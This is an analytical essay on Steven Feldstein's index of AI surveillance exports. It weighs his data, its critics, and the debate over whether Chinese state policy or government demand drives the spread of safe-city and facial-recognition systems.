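# Steven Feldstein on Chinese AI surveillance exports and who drives their spread

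## Feldstein's count of who sells AI surveillance to governments

AI surveillance is a state's use of systems that automatically analyse images, messages or records to monitor people. Police who once had to watch screens can now buy software that finds a face or number plate in the footage. Companies in China, the United States, Japan, Europe and Israel sell these systems to governments, and China's have reached the most countries. Since the late 2010s, researchers and politicians have disagreed about why. Some hold that the sellers, or the Chinese state behind them, push the technology abroad through price, credit or policy (the supply-side explanation). Others hold that it spreads mainly because governments want it for their own reasons (the demand-side explanation).

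Steven Feldstein leans towards the second view, though his best-known figures are about Chinese sales. He was US deputy assistant secretary of state for democracy, human rights and labor from 2014 to 2017, and now directs the Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank (Carnegie Endowment, *Steve Feldstein*). *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) listed which governments used AI surveillance, what type they used, and which companies supplied it. He called this list the AI Global Surveillance Index (AIGS Index), and it was one of the first of its kind.

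### What the index covers

Feldstein counts three kinds of system. A safe city is a package of cameras, networks, analysis software and a police command centre, sold to a city or national government. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, popularised the name. Feldstein includes "smart cities" only if they have a direct link to public security, since many only manage traffic or electricity. Facial recognition software compares faces in live or stored footage with a database of images. It is often sold as part of a safe city, so one purchase can put a country in two categories.

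Smart policing is the most loosely defined of the three. It means feeding large amounts of data (arrests, locations, biometric records, social media posts) into software that helps police find suspects or predict crimes. Feldstein's examples vary widely. PredPol, a program used by more than 60 American police departments, uses two to five years of a city's crime records to map the small areas where it forecasts the next offences. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities combine camera footage, checkpoint scans, health and bank records and DNA samples on one platform, and security forces detain the people it flags.

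He leaves out technology such as cloud computing, which surveillance depends on but which has many other uses. He also leaves out automated passport gates.

### From camera to command centre

Belgrade is a good example of how a safe city works, because Huawei described the project on its own website in 2018. The company took the description down soon after the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, published *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019). The group kept a copy of the description.

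High-definition cameras film streets and squares, and software reads number plates, analyses behaviour and can pick out faces. A broadband network carries the footage to a data centre, where a Huawei storage system keeps it for up to a year and lets police search it. Officers work from a command centre. Huawei rebuilt one for this purpose in Belgrade. In Nairobi, where the company installed 1,800 cameras, a command centre supports 195 police stations.

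Before a camera can recognise faces, someone must also install the matching software, switch it on and connect it to a database of known people. A camera capable of facial recognition may therefore go years without being used for it. Much of the argument in Serbia has been about whether the police ever took these steps.

The project began with nine test cameras at five sites, including the interior ministry's headquarters and a sports arena. Huawei and the ministry signed a partnership agreement in 2017, and 100 cameras followed at more than 60 sites. Early in 2019 the interior minister and the police director announced 1,000 cameras at 800 sites. SHARE Foundation, which published *Living under the watchful eye*, asked for the procurement papers, but the ministry called them confidential. It also asked for the crime analysis that the police director had cited on television as the basis for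 choosing the sites, and the ministry replied that no document contained it.

By 2021 activists had located at least 1,200 smart cameras around the city, Euronews (2021) reported, while the authorities denied that any facial recognition software was active. Reporters at RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, looked for cases of its use at protests or elsewhere in Serbia and found none, though they did find plainclothes officers filming demonstrators. The cameras are Chinese, but an anonymous source in the interior ministry later said that the ministry had bought and installed facial recognition programs from two other countries, NeoFace Watch from Japan's NEC and FindFace from Russia's NtechLab, according to The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026).

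### What the four Chinese firms sell

Huawei sells complete surveillance systems, from cameras to command centres, and provides staff to help run them. ZTE, another telecommunications company, also sells surveillance systems. In 2016, Marseille began a partnership with ZTE for a network of nearly 1,000 cameras and an operations centre, under the name Big Data of Public Tranquility.

Hikvision and Dahua are mainly camera makers. Hikvision has made AI a standard part of what it offers, according to *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, a review by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM. A shopper in the United States could order online the same model of facial recognition camera that Hikvision supplies in Xinjiang. Dahua's range includes cameras with enlarged sensors for AI recognition in poor light, according to ID Tech Wire's *Articles tagged with Dahua*. Products like these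 reach customers through shops and distributors as well as large government contracts, which makes them much harder to trace than a publicly announced safe city project.

NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier on Feldstein's list, is best known in this market for its matching software. In Georgia, the software works with 400 police cameras in Tbilisi and other cities, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition solution implemented in cities across Georgia*.

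### How Feldstein made the count

The index is based on published material. Feldstein's one full-time researcher and some volunteers went through 176 countries one at a time, reading news reports, company documents, academic articles and the work of campaign groups in English and other languages. They sorted their sources into three tiers of reliability. The first was major international papers and magazines such as the *New York Times* and the *Economist*, the second was major national media, and the third was blog posts and other weakly sourced web pages, which they used only after finding corroboration in several places. Most of the material dates from 2017 to 2019. Feldstein put all of it in an open online library, and economists later used his sources for a dataset of trade in AI surveillance systems.

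Feldstein recorded whether there was documented evidence of AI surveillance in each country and, if so, of what type. He left out eight countries, including Hungary, Belarus and Peru, because the evidence for them was only anecdotal. He did not score countries by how heavily they used the technology, because he thought that with so little information the scores would mostly reflect the researcher's own bias. Switzerland and China are therefore both recorded as a yes, whatever the scale of their surveillance. A yes also does not indicate abuse, because Feldstein did not try to separate lawful surveillance from unlawful, since governments hide too much of what they do.

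Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, under every type of government from closed autocracy to liberal democracy. Chinese companies supplied 63 of the 75, and 36 of those 63 had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and lending. Huawei alone supplied at least 50 countries. American companies were in 32, with IBM in 11, Palantir in nine and Cisco in six. Japan's NEC was in 14. The appendix lists Hikvision in 15 countries, ZTE in eight and Dahua in six.

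These figures overlap, because governments buy from more than one seller. If 63 countries out of 75 have Chinese technology and 32 have American, at least 20 must have both.

### The 2022 update

Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, raised the total to 97 countries out of 179. The new total is not directly comparable to the old one because he had also widened the subject to "AI and big data" and added a fourth category, social media surveillance.

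| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with any system | 75 | 97 |
| Safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | no category | 38 |

The 2019 paper counts 52 countries using smart policing in one passage and 53 in another. Feldstein's 2022 essay, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, describes the 2019 index as covering four types of surveillance technology, including social media monitoring, but the 2019 paper has three.

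All three original categories grew, so the new category cannot account for the whole rise. Facial recognition alone covers 78 countries in 2022, so the total for the three original categories must lie between 78 and 97, which is 3 to 22 more than in 2019. The increase is probably well above three, because the categories only partly overlap. In 2019 the largest covered 64 countries and all three together covered 75. But the addition of "big data" may also have loosened the criteria for each category.

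Either total is also hard to read as a measure of growth. The sources for the update reach back to 2012, and some of the new entries may be old systems that nobody had found the first time. A comparison in the 2019 paper has a similar problem. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, had reported Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries in 2018, and a year later Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. He took this as a sign of rapid spread, but two teams searching in different ways could have produced quite different numbers even if no government had bought anything new in between.

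### IPVM's critique

Soon after the index appeared, IPVM checked the sources in the online library against what it knew of the products. Some of the sources had nothing to do with AI. Feldstein had named Axis, a camera maker, as a supplier based on case studies from China and South Korea in 2009 and Argentina in 2013 that all described basic network cameras. He had named Pelco as a key company in the United States because of an article about a press release and a market report that IPVM considered dubious. His evidence for Infinova in the United States was a conventional camera system on the Los Angeles metro.

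Feldstein accepted the point about Axis and similar sources and said he had updated the index, though copies of the paper still in circulation name all three firms. He also removed an article about facial recognition in Canadian shopping malls because a private developer ran the malls. IPVM had also objected to a source on a smart city project in Markham, Ontario, that detects leaks in water pipes. Feldstein answered that he had filed it as background and never counted it, and he relabelled such items "non-surveillance" to make that clear.

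IPVM's larger complaint was that Feldstein had missed most of the market. Hikvision was selling AI cameras in virtually every country, and in one year had taken them on a promotional tour of 71 cities in 20 European countries. Dozens of smaller Chinese manufacturers had similar products. Feldstein replied that he was interested in large-scale use by governments. He wrote that a researcher learns little from a few standalone cameras in a police department, whereas 1,000 facial recognition cameras linked to an operations centre are "a much different story". The distinction is fair and excludes a great many private sales. But it fits badly with an index that records only whether a country has the technology, because a reader can't tell whether a "yes" means a few cameras or a large network.

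IPVM also argued that ranking companies by the number of countries in which each appeared mostly shows which firms document their safe city and smart city projects, something Huawei and IBM do better than others. It pointed out that SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company then worth $7 billion, appeared only under Mongolia, and that AnyVision, which it considered the largest such company outside China, appeared only under Israel. IBM ranked high although it had cancelled its video analytics programme in the spring of 2019. Feldstein did not really contest this. He said he did not want to leave companies out altogether but wanted to be accurate about who supplied what.

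The total of 75 countries is reasonably reliable as a minimum. The appendix never lists Axis, Pelco or Infinova as the only company in a country, and removing all three would not reduce the total. The count is less certain for the 18 countries, including Italy, Uganda and Serbia, where Huawei is the only company named. If Feldstein mistook an ordinary Huawei camera network for an AI system in one of them, that country might have to be removed. IPVM gave no example of such a mistake.

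IPVM objected that Feldstein had counted too few sales by Chinese companies, which strengthens his finding that they reach more countries than anyone else. In his 2022 essay, Feldstein cited an estimate that Hikvision and Dahua together held nearly 40 per cent of the world market for surveillance cameras, though that figure is not limited to cameras with AI. His finding that American and Japanese companies are also sellers still holds. The figure of 11 countries for IBM needs some care, because a city may or may not keep using a product after the company stops selling it.

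Huawei's lead over other Chinese companies is much less secure. Feldstein wrote that it was the leading vendor "by a huge factor", counting it in 50 countries and Hikvision in 15. But he also warned in the same paper that Huawei might have an incentive to advertise its capabilities while other firms kept their documents out of public view. If so, one would expect a gap like this. The appendix's entry for Serbia suggests how the count can miss other vendors. It lists only Huawei, but in that same year, according to The Geopost, the interior ministry's procurement plan mentioned an NEC facial recognition system, and a technology non-profit found a server for NtechLab's software in the country. The ministry never published the NEC tender.

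## The case that Beijing drives the spread

Chinese companies supply AI surveillance to more governments than companies from any other country do. Supporters of the supply-side explanation think the Chinese state is a large part of the reason. It lends foreign governments money to buy Chinese systems, trains their officials and subsidises the companies that make the systems.

### What supporters of this view argue

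In October 2017 Xi Jinping told a Communist Party congress that China's system was "a new option for other countries and nations". Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist then at the Council on Foreign Relations, opened *Exporting the China Model* (2020), her testimony to a US congressional commission, with that speech. In her essay *Yes, Virginia, China Is Exporting Its Model*, she calls it self-evident that Beijing wants other countries to copy its mix of authoritarian rule and capitalism. She concedes that Xi denied this, but only for a while and under criticism from abroad.

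Much of her evidence concerns training. Beijing holds two- to three-week seminars on online censorship and surveillance for officials from countries such as the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Tanzania, Vietnam and Zimbabwe have reportedly modelled cybersecurity laws on China's. Economy calls China "a full-service provider" because it offers the technology along with the laws and institutions. She says 50 or more countries are developing surveillance systems with Huawei's support.

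Freedom House had made a similar case a year or so earlier. In *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, Adrian Shahbaz (2018) reported that Chinese officials had held trainings or seminars for representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it covered. At one seminar for members of the Belt and Road Initiative, the visitors toured a company whose products monitor negative public opinion in real time. Shahbaz acknowledged that private Chinese firms might have their own reasons for investing abroad, but wrote that the firms were all "beholden to the government and its strategic goals".

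The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, pointed to data as another possible motive. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to build a national facial recognition system for Zimbabwe. Under the deal, Zimbabwe would send biometric data on millions of its citizens to China, where CloudWalk could use it to train its software to recognise darker-skinned faces better, making the software easier to sell elsewhere. The institute's researchers called this "data colonialism". Feldstein (2020), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, replied that they might be right about Zimbabwe, but that too few other examples had come to light to show a trend.

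The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has argued most directly that Beijing is pursuing a strategy. Its *Stemming the Flow* (2021) describes the exports as part of Beijing's plan to strengthen its own power and give foreign governments the means to copy parts of its system. Paul Scharre of CNAS writes in *How AI became 'the autocrat's new toolkit'*, an excerpt from his 2023 book, that China is "actively exporting" its model. He argues that state loans make the projects affordable for poorer countries and that Beijing offers them to gain political influence as well as money.

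Yet Scharre lists the companies' wish to make money and the international demand for surveillance first among the causes of the spread. He writes that China is not "foisting their model on an unwilling world". CNAS's *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), testimony drawn partly from his book, attributes the spread only "in part" to active promotion by the Communist Party. This is much closer to Feldstein's position than the talk of exporting a model suggests.

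The speeches and seminars are good evidence that Beijing wants other governments to admire and imitate it, but weaker evidence about who drives camera network sales. Shahbaz notes that outsiders often can't tell what happens at the seminars. A government that sends officials to one may also have already wanted a stricter law or a larger police system.

A more recent paper, Kenton Thibaut's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026), relies less on what Xi says. It examines the Digital Silk Road, the part of the BRI that covers telecommunications, data centres, smart cities and AI. Thibaut, a China researcher at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, calls it a flexible framework rather than one programme run from the top. The central government sets broad priorities, and companies and provinces interpret them to suit themselves. Alibaba and Tencent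 have presented investments in Southeast Asia as Digital Silk Road projects to win political support at home, though the investments mostly followed their existing commercial plans. Thibaut still concludes that the financing serves Beijing's strategic aims, because it ties other countries to Chinese technology and makes switching expensive.

### How a Chinese loan becomes a safe city

Most of the money comes from two state-owned banks, the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) and the China Development Bank. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, estimates that China had committed or financed over $74 billion of Digital Silk Road projects by 2021, according to Thibaut. A narrower dataset from AidData and the research organisation RAND lists 155 projects, worth $4.5 billion, that used or enabled AI in 65 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2017. Neither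 figure separates out surveillance, which lenders often finance as part of a larger smart city package.

Mauritius is one of the few cases in which the loan terms are public. China Eximbank provided $73.7 million for the country's safe city, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project*. A buyer's credit is a loan to a foreign customer for purchases from the lender's own country. This one runs for 20 years at a fixed interest rate of 2 per cent, with a seven-year grace period. If Mauritius pays only interest during the grace period, as is usual, it owes about $1.5 million a year for those seven years.

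These terms make it a soft loan, one on easier terms than the market offers. AidData puts the "grant element" at 56 per cent, meaning it values the repayments in today's money at 44 per cent of what the bank lent and treats the rest as a gift. The size of the gift depends on the market interest rate used for comparison. A rate of 10 per cent gives a result close to AidData's, while 5 per cent would reduce the gift to about 30 per cent of the loan.

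Feldstein explains that Chinese state loans of this kind require the borrower to hire Chinese firms, so the Mauritian government turned to Huawei. The government also appointed the national telephone company to provide the infrastructure, according to Mauritius Telecom's *About Safe City*. Huawei designed a system that pools video, images, voice recordings and other data for the police, according to its *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven*. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that there was no competitive bidding because the government used an exemption from its procurement rules. A Chinese state bank thus financed a Chinese company's sale through a loan that the Mauritian public repays.

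The share of the project covered by the soft loan is much less clear. ThePrint reports a $350 million loan to Mauritius Telecom, whereas AidData names the government as the borrower. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, puts the cost of the whole project at $455 million over twenty years. AidData's loan would cover about 16 per cent of that and ThePrint's about 77 per cent. AidData's record may describe only one of several loans, but the Mauritian government has published too little to establish whether it does.

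The loan terms also don't show who first wanted the cameras. Huawei writes that it was meeting the requirements of the Mauritian police and government, as a contractor would. The government said the project was a response to drugs and organised crime, though ThePrint points out that crime in Mauritius was at a record low when it began.

Other countries lend on similar terms. At Konza, a new technology city in Kenya, a Chinese concessional loan paid for a Huawei data centre and smart city systems, while the Italian government lent $400 million for roads, water pipes and sewers that an Italian firm would build, according to DatacenterDynamics. China differs in the scale of its finance. Thibaut cites a US government audit of infrastructure finance in five sectors from 2013 to 2021, which found that China provided $679 billion through the BRI and the United States provided $76 billion.

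### Subsidies, prices and buyers who might go without

China also subsidises the sellers. In his testimony Feldstein listed discounted loans from state banks, cheap land and electricity, and direct payments from government investment funds. He cited an estimate that China spends more than 3 per cent of its annual output on business subsidies of all kinds. He argued that this help lets companies such as Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision consistently underbid their rivals. When a poor African government receives a Chinese bid some 40 per cent below American or European ones, he suggested, the Chinese company predictably wins the contract.

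Feldstein did not tie the 40 per cent figure to a specific tender, so it is best read as an indication of what people in the market told him. Thibaut gives a similar figure for cloud services in Southeast Asia, where Chinese ones commonly cost 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. She attributes part of the difference to state support, which for Huawei has run to tens of billions of dollars. But she also mentions profits from other lines of business and price wars inside China, so a low bid does not prove a subsidy. Feldstein's contacts said another reason for choosing Chinese companies was that they were present in African markets and attended to customers' immediate needs when many Western firms did not.

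The buyers that matter most to the supply-side case are those that would have no system without Chinese help. In 2019 Feldstein named Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries where soft loans were particularly relevant and which "otherwise might not access this technology". He thought this raised troubling questions about how far Beijing was subsidising repressive technology.

His own appendix supports this claim better for some of the five countries than for others. It lists only Huawei for Laos and Uganda, and only two other Chinese firms, Dahua and SenseTime, for Mongolia. But it lists Japan's NEC for Kenya and a Russian firm, the Speech Technology Center, for Uzbekistan. Both governments had found at least one supplier outside China, though perhaps not for a system as large as the one Huawei offered.

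In Zimbabwe, the obstacle to buying Western equipment is legal as well as financial. The United States has imposed targeted sanctions, and Western companies that sell sensitive equipment to the government risk their reputations and possibly prosecution. Feldstein told the commission that Chinese companies had "eagerly stepped into the void" and were directly propping up an oppressive government. The supply-side explanation is most convincing here because the government had few other suppliers.

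### Huawei and the Chinese state

Feldstein wrote in 2019 that firms such as Huawei have far less independence from the Chinese government than they claim. If Huawei takes orders from Beijing, its sales are easier to read as state policy. Feldstein's evidence comes from press reports, official statements and academic work, and its quality varies a lot.

Part of the case is biographical. Ren Zhengfei, who founded Huawei in 1987, had been an officer in the People's Liberation Army. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Sun Yafang, who chaired Huawei's board from 1999 to 2018, had once worked for the Ministry of State Security. The magazine also mentioned allegations that Ren had been a high-ranking spymaster and might still be one. Feldstein repeated these as allegations and gave no evidence for them.

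Feldstein relied on a 2019 study of Huawei's ownership by Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke, who concluded that a trade union committee controls 99 per cent of the company's shares. He added that the committee is "in all likelihood" a proxy for the state. The study supports that inference, but nobody has documented the state using the committee to direct Huawei.

He also disputed Huawei's promise to "definitely say no" if the government demanded its users' data. He wrote that a 2015 Chinese national security law requires companies to give third parties access to their networks and to hand over source code or encryption keys on request.

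All this concerns what Beijing could make Huawei do, not whether it ever told the company to sell surveillance systems abroad. Feldstein called the issue of intent "perplexing". Huawei has strong commercial reasons to sell in poorer countries even without orders from Beijing. Security fears have shut it out of several rich markets, and it earned about $5.8 billion in Africa in 2019, by Thibaut's figures.

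### Uganda and Zambia

In the best-known accusation against Huawei in this field, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2019 that the company's technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. According to the newspaper, the technicians intercepted encrypted messages and social media, and used mobile phone data to track people's movements. Huawei staff also encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algeria and study the company's video surveillance system in Algiers. Uganda then agreed to buy a similar system with facial recognition for $126 million. Huawei denied the allegations.

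Feldstein has treated the report as reliable and used it in his testimony to illustrate how governments can misuse safe cities, but it only partly fits that purpose. The spying involved phones and messages, and technicians carried it out against a small number of targets. The facial recognition system came afterwards, and buying it is not itself evidence of abuse. If the newspaper was right, Huawei employees were willing to help an incumbent government against its rivals, and the company used its contacts with security officials to promote a much larger sale. That would make Huawei an active seller, but it wouldn't connect the spying to Beijing because, on this account, Ugandan and Zambian officials gave the instructions.

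### Do Belt and Road members buy more?

If Beijing's programme drives the spread, its members should have more Chinese surveillance technology than other countries and depend on it more. In *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge*, Feldstein (2020) identified 24 countries where Chinese firms appeared to be the main suppliers. Eight are in sub-Saharan Africa. Most have hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian rule, and their economies are small. The largest, South Africa's, ranked 33rd in the world. Feldstein wrote that many of the 24 could not get advanced surveillance without China's help.

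Of the 24 countries that rely mainly on Chinese suppliers, 14 (58 per cent) belong to the BRI, compared with 36 (57 per cent) of all 63 countries with Chinese systems. Governments that rely mainly on Chinese suppliers are therefore about as likely to be members as those that mix Chinese equipment with other makes.

Feldstein's 2019 paper defines the figure of 36 in two ways, and the choice between them affects the result. In the summary, it is the number of BRI members with Chinese AI surveillance, but later it is the number of members, out of 86, with AI surveillance from any supplier.

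| | BRI members (86) | Other countries (90) |
|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance from any supplier, if that is what the 36 counts | 36 (42%) | 39 (43%) |
| Chinese AI surveillance, if that is what the 36 counts | 36 (42%) | 27 (30%) |
| AI surveillance from any supplier, worked out from the appendix | 40 or 41 (47–48%) | 34 or 35 (38–39%) |

AI surveillance is no more common among members than elsewhere if the later wording is right, but Chinese systems are noticeably more common among members if the summary is right.

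The appendix favours the summary. Its table has six columns of ticks, for BRI membership, the three types of system, Chinese technology and American technology. Israel has five ticks and no Chinese company, so it must have a tick in every other column, including membership. The same reasoning applies to South Korea and Qatar. Members with any AI surveillance must therefore outnumber members with Chinese systems by at least three, so 36 can't be both figures. The table has 308 ticks, and Feldstein's published totals for the other five columns add up to 267 or 268, depending on which of his two figures for smart policing is correct. That leaves 40 or 41 ticks for membership. If his totals match the table, the 36 are very probably the members with Chinese systems.

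The figures are then 42 per cent for members and 30 per cent for non-members, which gives the supply-side case modest support. If membership made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Members are also somewhat more likely to have AI surveillance from any supplier, so part of the gap may come from the kind of country that joins.

Belt and Road membership does not reliably show whether a country has borrowed from China, because the agreement a government signs to join need not include a loan or a surveillance project. Mauritius received its soft loan although Feldstein's 2020 table does not mark it as a member, and Murday (2025), in *BRI and Human Security*, still treats its safe city as part of the initiative. A better test would compare countries that received Chinese loans for surveillance with similar countries that did not, but lenders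 and borrowers publish too few of the contracts to do this across Feldstein's 176 countries.

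## Feldstein's case that buyers and many sellers drive the spread

Eight months before he published his index, Feldstein (2019) himself took the supply-side view in *We Need to Get Smart About How Governments Use AI*. He said that China had grand strategic aims and that spreading AI to support authoritarianism abroad was part of its strategy. Just over a year later, he had dropped that claim.

### From strategy to opportunism

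In January 2019 Feldstein gave two reasons why Beijing would want to export AI. Countries whose political systems resembled China's would threaten it less, and governments that used Chinese technology to control their people would feel pressure to side with it. He offered little evidence that Beijing reasoned this way. The only official document he quoted was a press release from China's industry ministry. In the quoted passage, the ministry predicts that AI will modernise the economy and make China a "manufacturing and cyber superpower", but doesn't mention foreign governments. His examples of buyers, which included Zimbabwe, Pakistan, Singapore, Ecuador and Peru, were not all like-minded autocracies.

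In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, another early paper, Feldstein called China "a key proliferator" of AI to authoritarian and illiberal regimes. But he also argued that the technology costs less than human watchers, works well against opponents outside the regime, and makes a ruler less dependent on soldiers and police who might turn on him. A ruler would have these reasons to buy it regardless of what Beijing wanted.

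By September 2019, when the index came out, Feldstein saw only "some truth" in the claim that Chinese companies and officials were working together to arm like-minded governments. He wrote that it fitted Zimbabwe and Venezuela, but that elsewhere China was selling to liberal democracies as much as to authoritarian states. In February 2020 he went further, writing that he saw "limited signs" of a grand strategy and that China's conduct was opportunistic, varying with the country and with China's own interests. The heading of that passage, "No Evidence of a Grand Strategy", is stronger than the text beneath it. He didn't mention his earlier view or explain what had changed his mind, but it was probably the months he had spent counting buyers and sellers.

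Three months later, Feldstein also told the US congressional commission that the exports came with "an authoritarian mindset" that encouraged repressive use.

*The Rise of Digital Repression* (Feldstein, 2021) widened the subject from AI surveillance to digital repression, a state's use of information technology to watch, intimidate, censor or punish its opponents. Drawing on fieldwork in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia, Feldstein argued that a government's digital strategy depends on four domestic conditions, namely how repressive the government already is, who leads it, how capable the state is and how developed its technology is. He later told The Signal (2023) that autocrats had invested heavily in such tools because they saw their own people, as voters or as revolutionaries, as the biggest threat to their power.

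Feldstein has most recently given more weight to cost. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Shreya Joshi (2026) write that a small number of repressive states, led by China, were the main users of AI in 2021. They say the cost of running advanced models has since fallen sharply, so governments with less capacity can afford to use them. They call the result the "democratization" of repression. On the scale they use, the world's average level of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in countries including the United States, Argentina and Italy.

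Their picture of 2021 is hard to reconcile with Feldstein's own index, which counted 75 countries using AI surveillance two years earlier. It may be more accurate for AI used specifically for repression. Their explanation also doesn't fully support either side of the older argument. Cheaper computing lowers the price of surveillance from every seller, so if it is now a main cause of the spread, Chinese subsidies probably matter less than they did in 2019.

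Feldstein's new book is on another subject, technology and modern warfare. Hendrix (2026) interviewed him about it in October 2026 in *Steve Feldstein on Bytes, Bullets, Blood and Borders*.

### Buyers of every kind

In 2019 Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51 per cent of advanced democracies but 37 per cent of closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections. The figure was 41 per cent in both flawed democracies and autocracies that hold elections. He concluded that a country's type of government is a poor predictor of whether it will adopt the technology. If China were mainly equipping fellow autocracies, one would expect adoption to be higher in autocracies than in democracies.

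The gap between 51 and 37 per cent is less reliable than it looks. The groups are small: in a group of 27 countries, four more users would raise the share from 37 to 52 per cent. A search of published material is also most likely to miss AI surveillance in closed autocracies, because they have no free press and seldom publish contracts. The countries that Feldstein left out for lack of verifiable evidence include four autocracies (Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan). His figures therefore show that many democracies use AI surveillance, but not that democracies use it more than autocracies do.

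The 2022 update supports the same conclusion. Feldstein counted 52 democracies among the 97 countries using AI surveillance, about what one would expect if the type of government made no difference, since roughly half the world's countries are democracies. He also identified 67 "swing states", weak democracies and hybrid regimes that could become more democratic or more authoritarian. Of these, 44 (66 per cent) had AI surveillance, compared with 53 of the other 112 countries (47 per cent). Feldstein chose the swing states partly by his own judgement, so the difference may not mean much, but he thinks these are the countries where the technology could do most to weaken democracy. Fifty-five of the 67 belong to the Belt and Road Initiative.

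Governments also buy for different reasons. Feldstein writes that European democracies want to control migration and track terrorists, while Egypt and Kazakhstan want to contain dissent, yet they all buy very similar equipment. Saudi Arabia has used satellite-tracked wristbands and cameras that analyse video in real time to manage crowds on the pilgrimage to Mecca. In South Africa the reason was urban crime. In Arizona, on the Mexican border, the Israeli company Elbit has built dozens of towers that can spot a person 7.5 miles away.

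The seller's role can vary widely, as two French cities show. Marseille entered its partnership with ZTE to reduce crime, planned to double the number of cameras by 2020, and boasted that it would be the first safe city in France and Europe. In 2017, Huawei donated a system with improved cameras and a command centre to the northern town of Valenciennes to demonstrate the company's safe city model. In both cases a democracy acquired Chinese surveillance technology, but the seller did much more to bring this about in Valenciennes. The number of democracies on the list is therefore evidence against the idea that China sells mainly to autocracies, but much weaker evidence about whether buyers or sellers took the initiative.

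### Military budgets and wealth

Feldstein thinks military spending predicts adoption better than the type of government does. Of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets in 2018, 40 (80 per cent) had AI surveillance. That leaves 35 users among the other 126 countries in the index, or 28 per cent.

Much of this gap probably reflects wealth. Feldstein ranked countries by total military spending rather than by the share of income they spend, and large economies have large budgets. Japan is among the top 50, although it was then spending only about 1 per cent of its output on its military. Feldstein acknowledged that heavy spenders tend to have "higher economic and technological capacities" and to face particular threats. To separate the effects of wealth and security spending, one would have to compare countries of similar income that spend different shares of it on security. He suggested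 that future researchers look at spending on internal security, which would be more relevant to surveillance than spending on tanks and aircraft.

Feldstein's figures for Africa give the military explanation little support. In his 2020 testimony, he listed 13 African countries with advanced surveillance and wrote that they had "relatively robust military expenditures" in common. In his table, only Algeria, Morocco and South Africa ranked among the world's top 50 spenders. Botswana, the median of the 13, ranked 86th, and Mauritius ranked 141st.

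Even if wealth fully explains the pattern, it weakens one supply-side argument, that Chinese credit drives adoption. More than half of the 75 countries that use AI surveillance have one of the world's 50 largest military budgets, and most of those governments could pay for a camera network without a soft loan. Chinese credit can hardly explain why Germany or South Korea uses the technology.

Africa also shows that a Chinese presence alone does not spread advanced surveillance. Feldstein found Chinese digital projects of some kind, from telephone networks to data centres, in at least 47 of the continent's 54 countries, but advanced surveillance in only 13. He attributed the low uptake south of the Sahara mainly to poor internet access and other technological weaknesses. Chinese firms supplied all of the 13 except Namibia, though he told the commission that they often face stiff competition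 from companies based in liberal democracies.

### Many sellers in one country

Feldstein has used Saudi Arabia in at least three publications as an example of a government with many suppliers. Huawei is building safe cities there, Japan's NEC has sold facial recognition cameras, and the British arms manufacturer BAE has supplied mass surveillance systems, including technology to intercept internet traffic. Google and Microsoft run cloud servers there, and Amazon and Alibaba were considering a joint smart city project. Feldstein writes that most governments, especially those with ample resources, avoid depending on a single country or supplier.

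Under the rules of Feldstein's own index, only Huawei and NEC on this list are clear suppliers of AI surveillance. He did not count cloud computing, so Google and Microsoft would not qualify, and intercepting internet traffic was not one of his three categories. Still, NEC's presence shows that the Saudi government did not need China for facial recognition.

Saudi Arabia is also very rich. In 2019 Feldstein wrote that repressive governments rarely buy from a single source, but he listed no company other than Huawei for 18 countries, and a few months later he identified 24 countries that relied mainly on Chinese firms. Some of these countries may have other suppliers that his researchers didn't find. For now, the evidence that governments buy from several sources, as Saudi Arabia does, is strongest for rich ones.

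Companies from democracies sell to other repressive buyers. Pakistan's government paid the Canadian firm Sandvine $18.5 million for a system to monitor online traffic. Feldstein reports that European and American vendors have even exported AI surveillance tools to China, including to an organisation in Xinjiang.

More recent accounts describe a similar mix of suppliers. In 2026 The Geopost's source in the Serbian interior ministry spoke of Japanese and Russian facial recognition software in Serbia, where the cameras are Chinese. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, pointed to the long-standing role of Western firms and security agencies in the surveillance trade and to Pegasus, the phone-hacking software made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus targets chosen individuals, unlike a camera network, but it is relevant because governments shopping for surveillance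 technology know that democracies sell it too.

### What officials said about their choices

Feldstein also interviewed people in the buying countries. In Thailand, officials told him repeatedly that they practised "foreign policy balancing" and avoided leaning too far towards any side. One said, "We compromise, we negotiate, and we balance." An interior ministry official said that China had not offered any AI and that "Thais have to ask". Feldstein found no sign in these interviews of a concerted Chinese effort to sell advanced surveillance systems.

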